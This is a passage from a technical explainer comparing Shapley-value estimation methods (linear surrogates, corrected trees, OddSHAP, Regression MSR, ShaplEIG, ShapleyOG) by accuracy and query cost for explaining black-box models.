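| Artificial data 2 | 60 | 12 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Health survey | 79 | 1.1 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime | 101 | 7.1 | 0.75 | 0.17 |

Trees alone had higher error than linear regression on seven of the eight datasets, although six of the black boxes were ensembles of trees. With the correction, the error was lower than linear regression's on six datasets. OddSHAP had lower error than linear regression on all eight, and Regression MSR beat OddSHAP only on the film reviews and the images.

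Regression MSR's error on breast cancer data varied greatly with the setup. It was about a third of Leverage SHAP's in the experiments by Witter and colleagues, but 9.4 times Leverage SHAP's here. The two studies differed in the kind of black box being explained and in the software used to fit the trees.

Adding more interactions to OddSHAP reduces its error only up to a point. With 10,000 queries and about 1,000 terms, its error was at most one-sixth that of linear regression on each of the seven datasets shown. With many more terms, OddSHAP began to fit noise and its error rose again.

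### When a linear surrogate is the better choice

A linear surrogate for 20 features has 21 numbers to estimate. Fitting boosted trees also requires finding which features interact, and with few queries the trees can fit chance patterns that look like interactions. Witter and colleagues found that Regression MSR with trees was less accurate than Kernel SHAP when queries were scarce, and that it usually became more accurate than Leverage SHAP only as the number of queries grew.

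Witter and colleagues report that ProxySPEX, which uses the trees without the correction, estimates Shapley values more accurately than Kernel SHAP with up to about five queries per feature, but less accurately with more. This is probably because omitting the correction avoids its noise, which matters most with few samples, but leaves the trees' bias, which matters more as the other errors shrink. ProxySPEX's lead over the Lasso with many more queries doesn't contradict this result, because that comparison measured how well the methods predicted outputs for random masks, not how accurately they estimated Shapley values.

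ContextCite's linear surrogate is therefore still a sensible first choice when only a few dozen queries are available for a long context, unless the context is likely to repeat information. With 40 to 100 queries per feature, OddSHAP or corrected trees usually give more accurate Shapley values. Linear regression doesn't show interactions, however many queries are used.

### Using the surrogate to choose the next query

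All the methods described so far choose their masks by a fixed rule that ignores the outputs already recorded. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) uses the surrogate to choose the next mask. This is worthwhile when every query takes a lot of compute, for example when it requires retraining a model.

ShaplEIG's surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for every mask and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It assumes that similar masks have similar outputs. The similarity of two masks starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor below 1 for each feature that differs. ShaplEIG learns a separate factor for each feature. If the factor is 0.98 for "the" and 0.3 for "not", two masks that differ only in "the" should have almost the same output, while masks that differ in "not" may have very different outputs.

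At each step, ShaplEIG queries the mask expected to most reduce the uncertainty about all the Shapley values together. In tests with 8 to 101 features and up to 512 queries, it was the most accurate overall of the methods compared, which included Kernel SHAP, Leverage SHAP and Regression MSR. The choice of masks contributed to this result, because the same Gaussian process was less accurate overall with random masks. Always querying the mask with the most uncertain output often did worse than choosing randomly, since that output may provide little information about the Shapley values.

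ShaplEIG is slow to choose which masks to query. A run with 2,048 queries could take 23 hours, not counting the time for the queries themselves. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) reduced this time by a factor of 233 to 1,634 while keeping the average error about the same. It queries each mask with its opposite and models only the odd part of the black box. This halves the number of observations, which makes the slowest calculation up to eight times faster because its running time grows with the cube of that number. It also relearns the similarity factors only when the number of queries reaches a power of two, instead of after every query.

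The researchers compared ShapleyOG with six methods that choose masks by fixed rules, on 15 tasks with 13 to 111 features. On average, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every number of queries from 256 to 8,192, and it needed up to about half as many queries as OddSHAP for the same accuracy. Other methods had lower error on some tasks with at most 20 features, and the researchers don't yet know which properties of those tasks caused this.

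Whether ShapleyOG saves time depends on how long each query takes. When queries ran one after another, OddSHAP reached a given accuracy sooner at 0.01 seconds per query, but ShapleyOG was more accurate for the same total time at 0.1 seconds or more. OddSHAP can send all its queries at once, which would make it much faster on a service that processes them in parallel. ShapleyOG could also send queries in batches, because it chooses them without using new outputs until it next updates the similarity factors, but its own calculations would still take up to about 15 minutes for the larger tasks. For a user who pays per query, the number of queries may matter more than the time.
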